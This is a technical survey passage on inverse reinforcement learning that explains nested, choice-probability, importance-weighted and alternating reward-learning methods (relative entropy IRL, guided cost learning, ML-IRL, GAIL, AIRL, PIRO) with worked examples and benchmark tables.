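Sharma and colleagues brought this idea to IRL in 2017, using a reward built from features instead of an anchor. If the expert follows the estimated policy π̂, the values in all states, written as one vector, are

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ × Σₐ π̂(a) (r(a) − log π̂(a))

where I is the identity matrix and P holds the chances of moving from each state to each other state under π̂. (A constant that doesn't affect the policy is left out.) The reward parameters appear only in r. The program inverts the matrix once, before the outer loop starts, and each round then multiplies it by the new rewards, takes the softmax and compares average features as usual.

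With T sweeps per solve, Sharma and colleagues count about N × T × A × S operations for maximum-entropy IRL and S^2.4 + T × A × S for their own method. The factor of N is gone, which over 50 rounds suggests a very large saving. The measured times are more modest:

| 50 rounds on a grid | Maximum-entropy IRL | Choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 584 seconds | 271 seconds |
| 64 × 64 | 1,813 seconds | 552 seconds |
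| 128 × 128 | 15,062 seconds | 3,119 seconds |

With a neural-network reward, on a different task, the speedup was between four and six times. The shortfall probably arises because every round still runs a forward pass to find the new policy's state distribution, while the operation count includes only one such pass. The advantage grew with the discount factor, since the baseline's time rose steeply and the new method's barely changed. But the baseline solved its inner problem by value iteration, so part of that advantage might disappear against a baseline that uses Newton steps, as Su and Judd's advantage did.

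The faster method needs more demonstrations. On a 16 × 16 grid whose rewards came in small blocks, both methods did badly with fewer than 20 trajectories, and both matched the expert with more than 60. In between, maximum-entropy IRL got close to the expert, while the faster method lagged and varied more from run to run. On the task with the neural-network reward, the baseline needed about 20 trajectories and the faster method about 40. Counting choices state by state uses the data poorly because a count in one square gives no information about the square next to it. The nested algorithm pools data from all the states through the shared reward parameters. Kang mentions a compromise from economics, which is to fit the reward once, replace the raw frequencies with the fitted model's choice probabilities, and repeat.

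Memory is the other limit. On the 128 × 128 grid the inverse has 268 million entries and takes about 2 gigabytes. With a million states it would take 8 terabytes. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a program can solve one linear system per feature instead of storing the inverse.

### When the policy itself is known

When the user already has the expert's policy, for instance because the expert is a piece of control software, the program only has to evaluate that policy rather than find one. As Rawat and Rust explain, the value of a fixed policy comes from solving a single linear system, so it is a linear function of the reward. If the expert is strictly optimal, the requirement that no other action does better gives one linear inequality in the unknown reward for each alternative action in each state. Ng and Russell built a linear program from these inequalities in 2000.

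Suppose the expert always keeps a good machine and always replaces a worn one. Let x be the reward for keeping a good machine and y the reward for keeping a worn one, with the reward for replacement still zero. Evaluating the policy gives V = 6.90x for a good machine and 6.21x for a worn one. The inequalities then reduce to x ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0.62x. We can therefore learn from this expert only that the reward for keeping a good machine is nonnegative and that the reward for keeping a worn one is at most 62% of it.

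A linear program therefore needs a tie-breaker, such as preferring the reward under which the expert's actions win by the widest margin, and its answer depends on both the expert and the tie-breaker. The earlier expert, who sometimes replaced good machines and sometimes kept worn ones, gave exact values of 3.133 and 0.485 because, in the soft model, those apparent slips show how much better one action is than another. An error in the recorded policy does more damage in a linear program than in a likelihood, since one wrong action adds a false inequality that can exclude the true reward.

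Knowing the policy simplifies linear systems in the same way. The next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the state and u the control, and the expert applies u = Kx for some matrix K, known as the gain. The cost of each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, and the total future cost from x is xᵀPx. (Q here is a cost matrix, unrelated to the Q-function.) Finding P for a given cost normally means solving a nonlinear matrix equation. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* substitutes the expert's gain, estimated by regression, and gets two conditions:

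P = Q + KᵀRK + (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK)

(R + BᵀPB)K = −BᵀPA

Both are linear in the unknowns P and Q. The user picks R in advance to fix the scale, much as an anchor fixes the level. A convex solver then finds P and Q, though many cost matrices usually fit.

In the paper's test, on a power system with three state variables, the convex programs' advantage over an iterative baseline was accuracy rather than speed. They took 0.12 to 0.6 seconds, and the baseline took 0.35 to 0.5. Given the exact gain, the programs that used the system model recovered it to about 15 decimal places, while the baseline was off by 0.74. The programs do worse when the regression estimates the gain poorly. When the estimate was off by 2.5, the programs that imposed the conditions exactly had no solution. Versions that only penalised violations returned answers with errors of 1.57 and 3.02, which are large compared with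 the true gain's size of 1.83.

The paper also considers a controlled system that differs from the expert's. A gain that works there may not be optimal for any cost of the form above, so the paper adds a term to the cost that multiplies state by control. With that term, every stabilising gain is optimal for some cost, so finding such a cost is no evidence that the expert was optimising anything. The inner loop returns when the paper looks for one cost that suits a population of perturbed systems. This search takes 7,000 updates with 526 forward solves each, or about 3.7 million solves, which was still feasible with only three state variables.

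### When the transitions are only estimates

All these methods take the transition probabilities as given, but in most applications someone had to estimate them. If a researcher believes that good machines wear out 40% of the time instead of 50%, the reward for keeping one is estimated as 2.95 instead of 3.13. The error in the reward is the discount times the error in the probability times the difference in value between the two states, here 0.9 × 0.1 × 2.08. The values in this example are close together, but where one outcome is catastrophic, the difference can be as large as the whole range of rewards divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the same error of 0.1 in the probability could then change a reward by almost ten times the range of rewards.

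A researcher can't detect a mistaken transition table by checking the fit to the demonstrations. When every state-action pair has its own reward, the Hotz–Miller calculation reproduces the expert's choice frequencies exactly, whatever transition table is used. The demonstrations also contain few transitions for actions the expert avoids, which is where the estimates matter most. If a simulator is available, it is better to sample those transitions directly than to rely on the demonstrations.

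Both of the older econometric methods scale poorly as continuous state variables are added. Kang points out that the nested algorithm's computation grows exponentially with the number of these variables, as does the number of observations the choice-probability method needs to estimate the transitions well. Merging similar states or approximating the values with a neural network lets both methods handle larger problems, but the growth remains exponential. More recent estimators learn directly from the recorded next states instead of using a transition table, which makes them candidates for fixed datasets.

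## Reweighting one batch of trajectories

A user who can run the system but doesn't know its transition probabilities can still avoid the N forward solves. The second term of the gradient is an average over the trajectories that the soft-optimal policy would produce. The user can estimate this average from another policy's trajectories by weighting each one by how much more or less likely it is under the soft-optimal policy. This method is called importance sampling, and the weights are called importance weights.

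### The closest distribution to a baseline

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline policy, which might simply choose actions at random. Let B(τ) be the probability that the baseline produces trajectory τ, fᵢ(τ) the discounted total of feature i along it, and f̂ᵢ the expert's average of that feature. The method looks for the distribution P that stays as close as possible to the baseline while roughly matching the expert:

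minimise over P: Σ P(τ) log(P(τ)/B(τ))

subject to: |Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − f̂ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature, and Σ P(τ) = 1

The first line is the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero when P equals B and grows as P puts more probability on trajectories that the baseline rarely produces. The tolerance εᵢ is there because a handful of demonstrations gives only a rough average.

To solve this, attach a multiplier θᵢ to each feature constraint and η to the last one. Setting the derivative with respect to a single P(τ) to zero gives

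log(P(τ)/B(τ)) + 1 − θ·f(τ) + η = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = B(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ B(τ) exp(θ·f(τ))

The multipliers θ are the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tolerances become a penalty of εᵢ|θᵢ| on each weight, so a feature whose average the demonstrations barely determine gets a weight of zero. Fitting θ then means maximising a concave function whose gradient is f̂ᵢ − Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − εᵢ sign(θᵢ). *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that, with a uniform baseline and trajectories of equal length, this is the 2008 maximum-entropy model.

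### Why the transition probabilities cancel

The probability of a trajectory is a product of two parts. D(τ) collects the starting-state and transition probabilities, which nobody knows. U(τ) collects the baseline's action probabilities, which the user chose. So B(τ) = D(τ)U(τ). If the recorded trajectories came from a sampling policy with action probabilities μ(τ), each had probability D(τ)μ(τ) of appearing. The importance weight is the target divided by the sampling probability, and D appears in both:

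w(τ) = D(τ)U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / (D(τ)μ(τ)) = (U(τ)/μ(τ)) exp(θ·f(τ))

Dividing the weights by their total removes Z as well. The gradient estimate for n recorded trajectories is then

f̂ᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼ fᵢ(τⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ − εᵢ sign(θᵢ)

Only the exponential changes when θ changes, so the same trajectories serve every reward update:

```
run the sampling policy once; store n trajectories and their features
repeat for N rounds:
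    weight each trajectory by (U/μ) × exp(θ · features)
    divide the weights by their total
    θ ← θ + α × (expert average − weighted average − tolerance term)
```

With 1,000 trajectories and 290 features, a round takes a few hundred thousand multiplications. The user still has to solve the forward problem once at the end to turn the reward into a policy. The method also needs μ, so it can't use logs from an unknown policy, though some offline methods can.

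In the three-state example, an agent that flips a coin at every decision reaches state 3 in a quarter of its episodes. If a batch of 100 such episodes contains 25 successes, the weighted average is 25e^θ/(75 + 25e^θ), which is 0.25 at θ = 0, 0.50 at θ = 1.1 and 0.646 at θ = 1.7. The soft Bellman solver gave the same three values. If the batch contains 30 successes instead, the fitted θ falls from 2.48 to 2.23. If it contains none, the weighted average is zero for every θ, so the gradient stays positive and θ grows without limit.

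### The original experiments

Boularias and colleagues compared their method with a maximum-entropy method that first estimated a transition table from sampled trajectories, and with a nested maximum-margin method that ran reinforcement learning at every reward update. They gave each IRL method 10 demonstrations. On the first two tasks, they used the true transition probabilities to compute the best policy for each learned reward, so that differences in policy training wouldn't affect the comparison.

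The first task was a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states. Relative entropy IRL and the table-based method both came close to the expert, but the table-based method had an advantage because it was given the possible transitions between states and had to estimate only the chance that an action succeeds. The nested method did worse because its inner loop needed so many trajectories.

The second was a 50 × 50 grid on which 30% of moves failed and each episode began in a random square. The table-based method estimated a poor model, missed the large reward at the goal, and produced policies that earned an average reward of zero. Relative entropy IRL found a reward similar to the expert's from only 10 random trajectories.

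The third task was ball-in-a-cup, the children's game of swinging a ball on a string into a cup. The demonstrations were motion-capture recordings of successful human throws, and the reward had 290 features. Once the method had 1,000 sampled trajectories, policies trained on the learned reward caught the ball every time. The nested method needed more trajectories. However, it helped that the final policy search started from seven other recorded throws, altered just enough that the ball missed.

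### When one trajectory carries all the weight

If the sampling policy was equally likely to produce each of five trajectories, and their scores θ·f under the current reward are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, then their weights are 1, 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 403.4. The last trajectory has 93% of the total weight, so the weighted average of the five trajectories' features is essentially that one trajectory's features.

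The effective sample size measures this. It is 1/Σw², where the weights w sum to 1, and it equals n when all weights are equal. Here it is 1.16. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for language models, explains that a weighted gradient is about as noisy as an unweighted one computed from a number of samples equal to the effective sample size.

The problem gets worse as learning proceeds, because the reward weights usually start near zero and grow:

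| Reward weights, as a fraction of their final size | Scores | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1.2 |

A bigger batch can still have a small effective sample size. *Variance-Reduced Model Predictive Path Integral via Quadratic Model Approximation* (2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which 100 samples with weights of the same exponential form had an effective sample size of 1.1.

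Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that under fairly general conditions about exp(D) samples are enough, where D is now the relative entropy of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. This also holds for weights divided by their total. When the samples come from the baseline, D is the quantity that relative entropy IRL minimises. The threshold is approximate, and *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) stresses that the full bounds also depend on how often the logarithm of a weight is far from its average.

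Relative entropy adds up over decisions, so the number of samples grows exponentially with the horizon. Suppose the target policy picks the better of two actions 90% of the time, independently at each decision:

| Decisions per episode | Threshold if the sampling policy flips a coin | Threshold if it picks the better action 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,600 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.5 million | 4 |
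| 100 | 10 quadrillion | 39 |

By this arithmetic, 10 random trajectories of 100 steps should not have been enough on Boularias and colleagues' grid. It isn't clear why they were, but one likely reason is that the best policy depends only on the relative sizes of the rewards, so a poor estimate of the averages can still lead to a good policy.

Monitoring the weights catches some failures. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest tracking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated batches, and trusting the estimate only when that share is small, say below 1%. They prove that the usual check, estimating the variance from the same samples, can be passed long before the estimate is accurate. But neither the largest share nor the effective sample size can reveal a region that the batch missed. In the tree with a single rewarded leaf among a million, a batch that never reaches the leaf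 has equal weights and the maximum effective sample size. It therefore also helps to check whether any sampled trajectory scores about as well as the demonstrations.

### Moving the sampling policy towards the reward

The right-hand column of the table suggests the remedy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the ideal distribution to sample from is proportional to exp(reward), which is the very distribution the user can't compute. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, approach it gradually. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

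1. Run the current sampling policy for a few episodes and add them to the stored batch.
2. Update the reward, with importance weights computed over the whole batch.
3. Take one policy-improvement step towards the new reward plus an entropy bonus.

Old episodes remain useful because each episode's weight divides by its average probability under all the sampling policies so far. Finn and colleagues had to add demonstrations to the sampled set when each update used only a few trajectories. Without them the objective often became unbounded, much as θ does in the three-state example when no episode reaches state 3. The expert's probability of producing each demonstration is unknown, so the program estimates it by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrations.

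The main tests were on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. A person guided the robot's arm through each task 20 to 30 times. Finn and colleagues used a neural network as the reward and compared their method with relative entropy IRL, adapted to neural-network rewards.

| Task and reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: its own final policy | Guided cost learning: new policy trained on the learned reward |
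|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate in a rack, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds into a cup, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring almonds, simpler reward | 0% | 0% | not tested |

On the plate task, relative entropy IRL used 100 sampled episodes and guided cost learning used 90, so the number of samples does not explain the gap. In simulated navigation, reaching and peg-insertion tasks, giving the older methods more samples generally did not help, because every sample came from the same distribution.

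A separate test measured the effect of removing parts of the method on a simple simulated point mass, where the true distribution was known. Dropping the importance weights, as some earlier work had recommended, gave trajectories with about the right average but far too much spread, while dropping the entropy bonus gave trajectories with no spread.

This puts some reinforcement learning back into each round, but only one improvement step, and the policy carries over to the next round, so the total is closer to one forward solve than to N. Ninety episodes of 100 steps are 9,000 interactions, or seven and a half minutes of robot motion at 20 steps per second. The figure is this low because the sampling policy began as a controller fitted to the demonstrations, so it was already near good behaviour, and because the optimiser fitted local linear models of the robot's motion, which takes far fewer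 episodes than general deep reinforcement learning. A policy that started at random with a sparse reward would face the exploration problem again.

The last column of the table shows how well a new policy performs when trained on the learned reward. On the pouring task, the new policy got only 34% of the almonds into the cup. Finn and colleagues concede that on hard tasks the reward explains the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward. Alternating adversarial training later developed from the same scheme.

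### Recent variations

Work since 2025 mostly changes where the trajectories come from. *HAD-Gen* (2025) learns rewards for human driving by comparing each recorded trajectory with a limited set of smooth alternatives from the same starting situation. It generates these from polynomials, so no policy has to learn to drive first. This suits problems where a person can describe the plausible alternatives in advance, which is much harder to do for the movements of a robot hand than for those of a car.

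In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) generate each new trajectory by solving a control problem for the current reward. This reintroduces the inner solve, but the method needs few rounds. On three obstacle courses for a simulated point mass, it converged in 6, 2 and 2 rounds while keeping only the latest trajectory. A round may need up to ten solves, because the program tests each reward change on the resulting trajectory before accepting it. The weights leave out the sampling probability, so they don't give a consistent estimate of Z, and the method relies on this test to compensate. When Mehrdad and colleagues removed the test on one of the courses, the method failed to recover a good reward.

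*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) aims to infer an adversary's goals while the adversary is still moving. Guided cost learning's objective contains the logarithm of a sum, which prevents updates one observation at a time. Ghanem and colleagues replace this logarithm with an upper bound that is a plain sum, then update both the reward and the sampling controller after every observation. They report better results than several leading IRL methods on benchmark tasks.

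More recently, *rePIRL* (2026) applied this approach to language models, learning a reward for the steps of a model's reasoning from expert solutions. It samples from a policy that is not yet optimal for the current reward and corrects the bias with importance weights. With language models, each weight is a product of factors, one for each token (word fragment) in the answer, and *Stable Asynchrony* warns that small changes in these factors multiply into extreme weights. The usual fix is to cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased.

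### Mistaking luck for preference

In a random environment, the formula for P(τ) treats lucky outcomes as if the agent had chosen them. The 2008 method has the same flaw, and none of these samplers corrects it.

Suppose an expert makes one decision. The safe action scores 0, and a gamble scores +1 or −3 with equal chances. The true reward is the score, so θ = 1. The gamble is worth −1 on average, and a soft-optimal expert takes it 27% of the time, for an average score of −0.27. With a baseline that picks each action half the time, the formula at θ = 1 describes an agent that gambles 58% of the time and wins 98% of its gambles, averaging +0.54. Matching the expert's average of −0.27 requires lowering θ to 0.11. That estimate would mean the expert hardly cares about the score, and more data won't correct it.

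A test that computes the best policy for the learned reward would not reveal the error, because the safe action is best under both θ = 0.11 and θ = 1. Boularias and colleagues evaluated their racetrack and grid results this way, and both environments had random transitions. Good scores there show that the learned reward led to good decisions, but not that its size was right. The size matters for predicting how often the expert gambles, because a soft-optimal agent with θ = 0.11 would gamble 47% of the time instead of 27%. Methods built on the soft Bellman equation avoid the problem because they average over the possible next states before they compare actions.

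## Updating reward and policy in turn

Guided cost learning takes one policy-improvement step per reward update, without ever solving the forward problem to completion. Many later methods also alternate these updates but drop guided cost learning's importance weights. They treat the partly trained policy's trajectories as if they came from the soft-optimal policy, as the gradient formula requires. This works if the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to stay close to soft-optimal for the current reward.

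### A problem with two levels

IRL is one optimisation problem inside another:

upper level: choose θ to maximise L(θ), the log-likelihood of the expert's actions under π_θ

lower level: π_θ is the policy that maximises the reward r_θ plus entropy

*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more general form, in which the upper level can use any measure of mismatch between the policy and the demonstrations. If a reward has several optimal policies, the problem also needs a rule for choosing among them. Maximum-entropy IRL doesn't need this rule because the entropy bonus makes the optimal policy unique.

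The nested algorithm solves the lower level completely for every θ. As with warm starting, though, a small change in the reward changes the optimal soft Q-values only slightly, so a policy that was nearly optimal for the last reward is nearly optimal for the next one. A single improvement step then brings it closer to optimal.

### Maximum-likelihood IRL

Zeng and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm with a convergence guarantee in 2022. They call it maximum-likelihood IRL, or ML-IRL:

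```
repeat for K rounds:
    compute the current policy's soft Q-values under the current reward
    new policy ← softmax of those Q-values
    draw one expert trajectory and one trajectory from the new policy
    θ ← θ + α × (reward gradient on expert's − reward gradient on learner's)
```

The first two lines of the loop are one step of soft policy iteration. The Q-values measure the value of each action if the agent then follows its current policy, whereas a full solve would measure it if the agent then behaved optimally.

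In the three-state example, θ is 1.1 at the start of round 2, and the learner still chooses between its two actions with equal probability at every decision. At the second decision, the softmax gives a 0.750 chance of advancing from state 2, the same as the full solve. At the first decision, however, the Q-value of advancing still assumes a 0.5 chance of advancing from state 2, so the new policy advances with probability 0.634 instead of 0.667. The learner's average in state 3 is then 0.476 instead of 0.500, and the gradient is 0.324 instead of 0.300. The gradient is 8% too large but has the right sign, and one more policy step at the same θ would remove the error.

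Sampling adds a much bigger error. In round 1, the expert's average is 0.8 and the learner's is 0.25. With one trajectory from each, the estimated gradient is +1 in 60% of cases, 0 in 35% and −1 in 5%. These estimates average to the correct 0.55, but each one is off by at least 0.45, so the step size α has to be small enough for the noise to average out over many rounds.

### How far the policy lags behind

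A small α also keeps the policy close to optimal. Let the Q error be the largest gap between the current policy's soft Q-values and the optimal ones for the current reward. Zeng and colleagues prove that

new Q error ≤ γ × old Q error + 2L × (size of the last change in θ)

where L is the most that a Q-value can change per unit of change in θ. The policy step shrinks the old error by a factor of γ. The change in θ counts twice because it alters both the current policy's Q-values and the optimal ones.

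With γ = 0.9, a change term of 0.01 and a starting error of 1, the bound falls quickly at first and then levels off:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Q error | 1 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0.1 |

When the Q error is 0.1, each policy step removes 0.01 and each reward step adds 0.01 back, so the error stays at 0.1. If there are two actions, Q errors of this size can raise an action's probability from 50% to at most 55%.

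L is itself proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so for a given reward step the limit is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)². If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the limit rises from 0.1 to 10, and the reward step has to be a hundred times smaller to bring it back to 0.1. This is a worst case, but it suggests lowering the reward's step size whenever the horizon gets longer.

Zeng and colleagues set α in proportion to 1/√K. The average error in the policy's log-probabilities and the average squared gradient of L then both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so halving either takes four times as many rounds. Larger steps would leave the policy further behind, and smaller ones would slow the reward's progress. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) reaches the same rate for the squared gradient by slowly increasing the number of inner steps, from one in the first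 round to five in the ten-thousandth.

The guarantee for ML-IRL assumes that the reward's gradient is bounded and smooth, which is a mild condition. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy. Even the three-state example breaks this condition, because the agent can't leave state 3. Finally, the influence of the starting state must decay at a geometric rate under every policy.

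The third assumption is that the learner knows the current policy's soft Q-values exactly. Computing them from a table of transitions requires solving a linear system or sweeping repeatedly over the states in every round, so a "single" policy step still involves some extra computation. Exact values aren't available without such a table.

The algorithm is also guaranteed only to approach a point where the gradient is zero. This point is a global maximum if the reward is linear in its features, because L is then concave, but it may be only a local optimum if the reward is a neural network.

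### The 2022 results

For robot control, Zeng and colleagues replaced the exact step with soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a Q-network and a policy network together. They started each round with the previous round's networks, trained them for ten episodes, and then updated the reward once using five learner trajectories. The reward network's step size was 0.0001, a thirtieth of the step size for the Q-network and policy network.

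They tested the method in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with a single demonstration per task. Training took 1 million environment interactions on Hopper and 2 million on the other tasks, compared with a billion in the earlier estimate of 200 full solves at 5 million each. The table gives average returns over six runs:

| Task | Cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | ML-IRL, reward on states | ML-IRL, reward on states and actions | Expert |
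|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

IQ-Learn learns a Q-function instead of a reward. Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce its Ant and Humanoid scores, so they report the ones from the IQ-Learn paper. f-IRL, which they also ran as a single loop, learns a reward that depends only on the state.

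ML-IRL clearly outperforms behavioural cloning here, but its lead over f-IRL is mostly within the spread between runs. On Hopper, for example, ML-IRL scored 3,122 ± 287 and f-IRL scored 3,075 ± 237. GAIL did worse partly because it had only one demonstration; with ten, its score on Ant rose from 1,154 to 4,234. The table shows that alternating updates can produce good policies, but it doesn't show how much computation they save, because it includes no nested method. Zeng and colleagues also report that ML-IRL's reward transferred better than those of the other methods to an ant with two disabled legs.

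### Alternation with a classifier

Alternating updates were already common in adversarial imitation. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes the nested algorithm as dual ascent, in which the reward values are the dual variables and every update to them requires solving the primal problem, reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, GAIL, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's and uses the classifier's output as the reward.

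Let D(s,a) be the classifier's probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. In a common version, the learner's reward is −log(1 − D). If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the learner does, an ideal classifier gives D = 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. If they visit it equally often, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. If the expert visits it a third as often, D is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. The learner therefore earns more reward by visiting pairs that it has so far visited less often than the expert.

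*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a round of GAIL as collecting trajectories, then taking one gradient step on the classifier and one policy step. *Exciting Action* (2024), which applies GAIL to simulated humanoids with muscles, confirms that neither loop runs to completion in practice. The policy step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the new policy's action probabilities can move from the old one's. Ho and Ermon explain that the algorithm they built on needed this limit because the gradient estimates are noisy enough to make unrestricted steps diverge.

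Once the learner matches the expert, the classifier can do no better than 0.5 everywhere and the reward is the same for every action. GAIL therefore produces a policy but no reward that anyone could reuse. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with a method called AIRL, which builds the policy's own action probability into the classifier:

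D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the learner maximises f plus an entropy bonus, and f corresponds to the reward in maximum-entropy IRL. If f is unrestricted, it becomes the log of the expert's policy, which only rewards the agent for copying the expert. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), so that h can absorb the potential shaping and g can represent the reward. They prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the transitions meet a further technical condition.

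AIRL has been hard to use. Zeng and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it performed poorly even after extensive tuning.

### The search that remains

Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that smaller steps don't remove the need for exploration. They tracked GAIL-style training over its first 100,000 interactions and measured the gap between the expert's return and the learner's under the classifier's current reward. The gap repeatedly rose because, while the learner slowly improved on one reward, the classifier found another difference between learner and expert and changed the reward to target it. Ren and colleagues conclude that any adversarial method has to solve a potentially hard exploration problem at least once. Even if the outer loop always proposed the true reward, the learner would still have to find the behaviour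 that earns it.

The tree with a million leaves illustrates this. A learner that takes one policy step per reward update still earns nothing until it happens to reach the rewarded leaf. Alternation can remove the factor of N from the total work, but the learner must still find that leaf for the first time. The guarantee for ML-IRL is consistent with this because it relies on exact Q-values, which already reflect a distant reward at the root. A learner that has to estimate those values from its own episodes doesn't start with that information.

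### When the reward outruns the policy

Even without an exploration problem, alternation can fail if the reward changes too fast. In a simple example, an expert makes a single decision and picks the first of two actions 80% of the time. The reward is θ for the first action and 0 for the second, so the correct θ is log 4, or about 1.39. The learner starts with θ = 0 and picks each action with probability 0.5. In each round, its log-odds of choosing the first action move a tenth of the way towards θ, and then θ changes by 2 × (0.8 − the learner's probability of choosing the first action).

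| Round | 5 | 9 | 17 | 21 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 2.48 | 3.05 | 2.05 | 1.38 | 0.78 |
| Learner's chance of the first action | 62% | 79% | 89% | 88% | 80% |

The reward climbs to more than twice its correct value while the policy catches up. Then the policy overshoots and the reward falls. At round 21, θ is almost exactly right, but the policy is still responding to the earlier, larger values, so θ keeps falling.

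At round 29, the learner matches the expert and the gradient is close to zero, so a user might well stop there with the wrong reward, 0.78. A new policy trained to completion on that reward would choose the first action only 69% of the time. With the reward from round 9, it would do so 95% of the time. With a step size of 0.1 instead of 2, θ approaches 1.39 without overshooting, but needs roughly 200 rounds to get within 1% of it.

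Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) showed these swings in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the returns of individual GAIL runs on Ant rose and fell throughout training. They also varied the number of classifier steps per policy step from 0.1 to 20 and found GAIL highly sensitive to the ratio. Too many classifier steps produce a nearly perfect classifier, with D close to zero for everything the learner does. The reward −log(1 − D) is then also close to zero everywhere, so it barely changes when the policy improves slightly.

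A user can test for lag by freezing the reward and continuing to train the policy. If the policy's return under the frozen reward, including the entropy bonus, keeps rising, the policy was behind. Training a new policy from scratch on the same reward is a stricter test, because it also detects the situation at round 29. It requires one full forward solve, which is practical at the end of a run. A user can also repeat the run with the reward's step size cut to a third. If the learned reward changes a lot, the two step sizes were probably too close together.

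### Limiting the reward step

The guarantee for ML-IRL concerns averages over all rounds, so any single reward update can still make the demonstrations less likely. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, set out to rule this out. Evaluating the likelihood for a new reward requires the soft-optimal policy's return, entropy included, and therefore a new forward solve. Chen and colleagues use the old policy's return instead:

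surrogate(θ) = expert's return under r_θ − old policy's return under r_θ

At the current θ, the surrogate has the same value and the same gradient as the likelihood. Further away it is too optimistic, because the old policy is no longer the best response to the new reward. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

likelihood(θ) ≥ surrogate(θ) − C × (largest change in any reward)

The right-hand side equals the likelihood at the current θ, so an update that maximises it can't lower the likelihood. This guarantee assumes that the learner solves the forward problem exactly after each update. Chen and colleagues call the scheme trust region reward optimisation.

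The constant C is too large for the scheme to work as written. For two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.9, C is about 111,000. Changing every reward by at most one unit can raise the surrogate by at most 2/(1 − γ), which is 20. The penalty exceeds the gain for any discount and any number of actions, so the right-hand side is largest when the reward doesn't change, and the procedure, if followed exactly, would never change the initial reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and makes the updates too small.

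The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with an adjustable penalty weight. After each update, it measures how much the reward changed on a sample of expert and learner data. It raises the weight if the change was well above a target and lowers it if the change was well below. Each round consists of several SAC updates followed by several reward steps under this penalty. With one SAC update and one reward step per round and no penalty, PIRO reduces to the same alternation as ML-IRL.

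Chen and colleagues compared the two using one demonstration per task, or ten for the robot hand:

| Task | ML-IRL | PIRO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,383 | 5,967 | 5,926 |
| Walker | 4,795 | 5,644 | 5,525 |
| Hopper | 3,316 | 3,362 | 3,633 |
| Ant in a small maze | 4.2 | 25.7 | 35.6 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 0.9 | 9.4 | 26.9 |
| Ant in a large maze | 0.3 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | −251 | 254 | 1,063 |

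The gains on the walking tasks were modest. The methods differed much more on the mazes, where PIRO's learning curves still fluctuated. PIRO's rounds took 96 to 178 seconds and ML-IRL's took 93 to 166, so controlling the reward step added little time. GAIL's rounds took 3 to 14 seconds, but a round means something different in each method, so these figures don't give the total running time.

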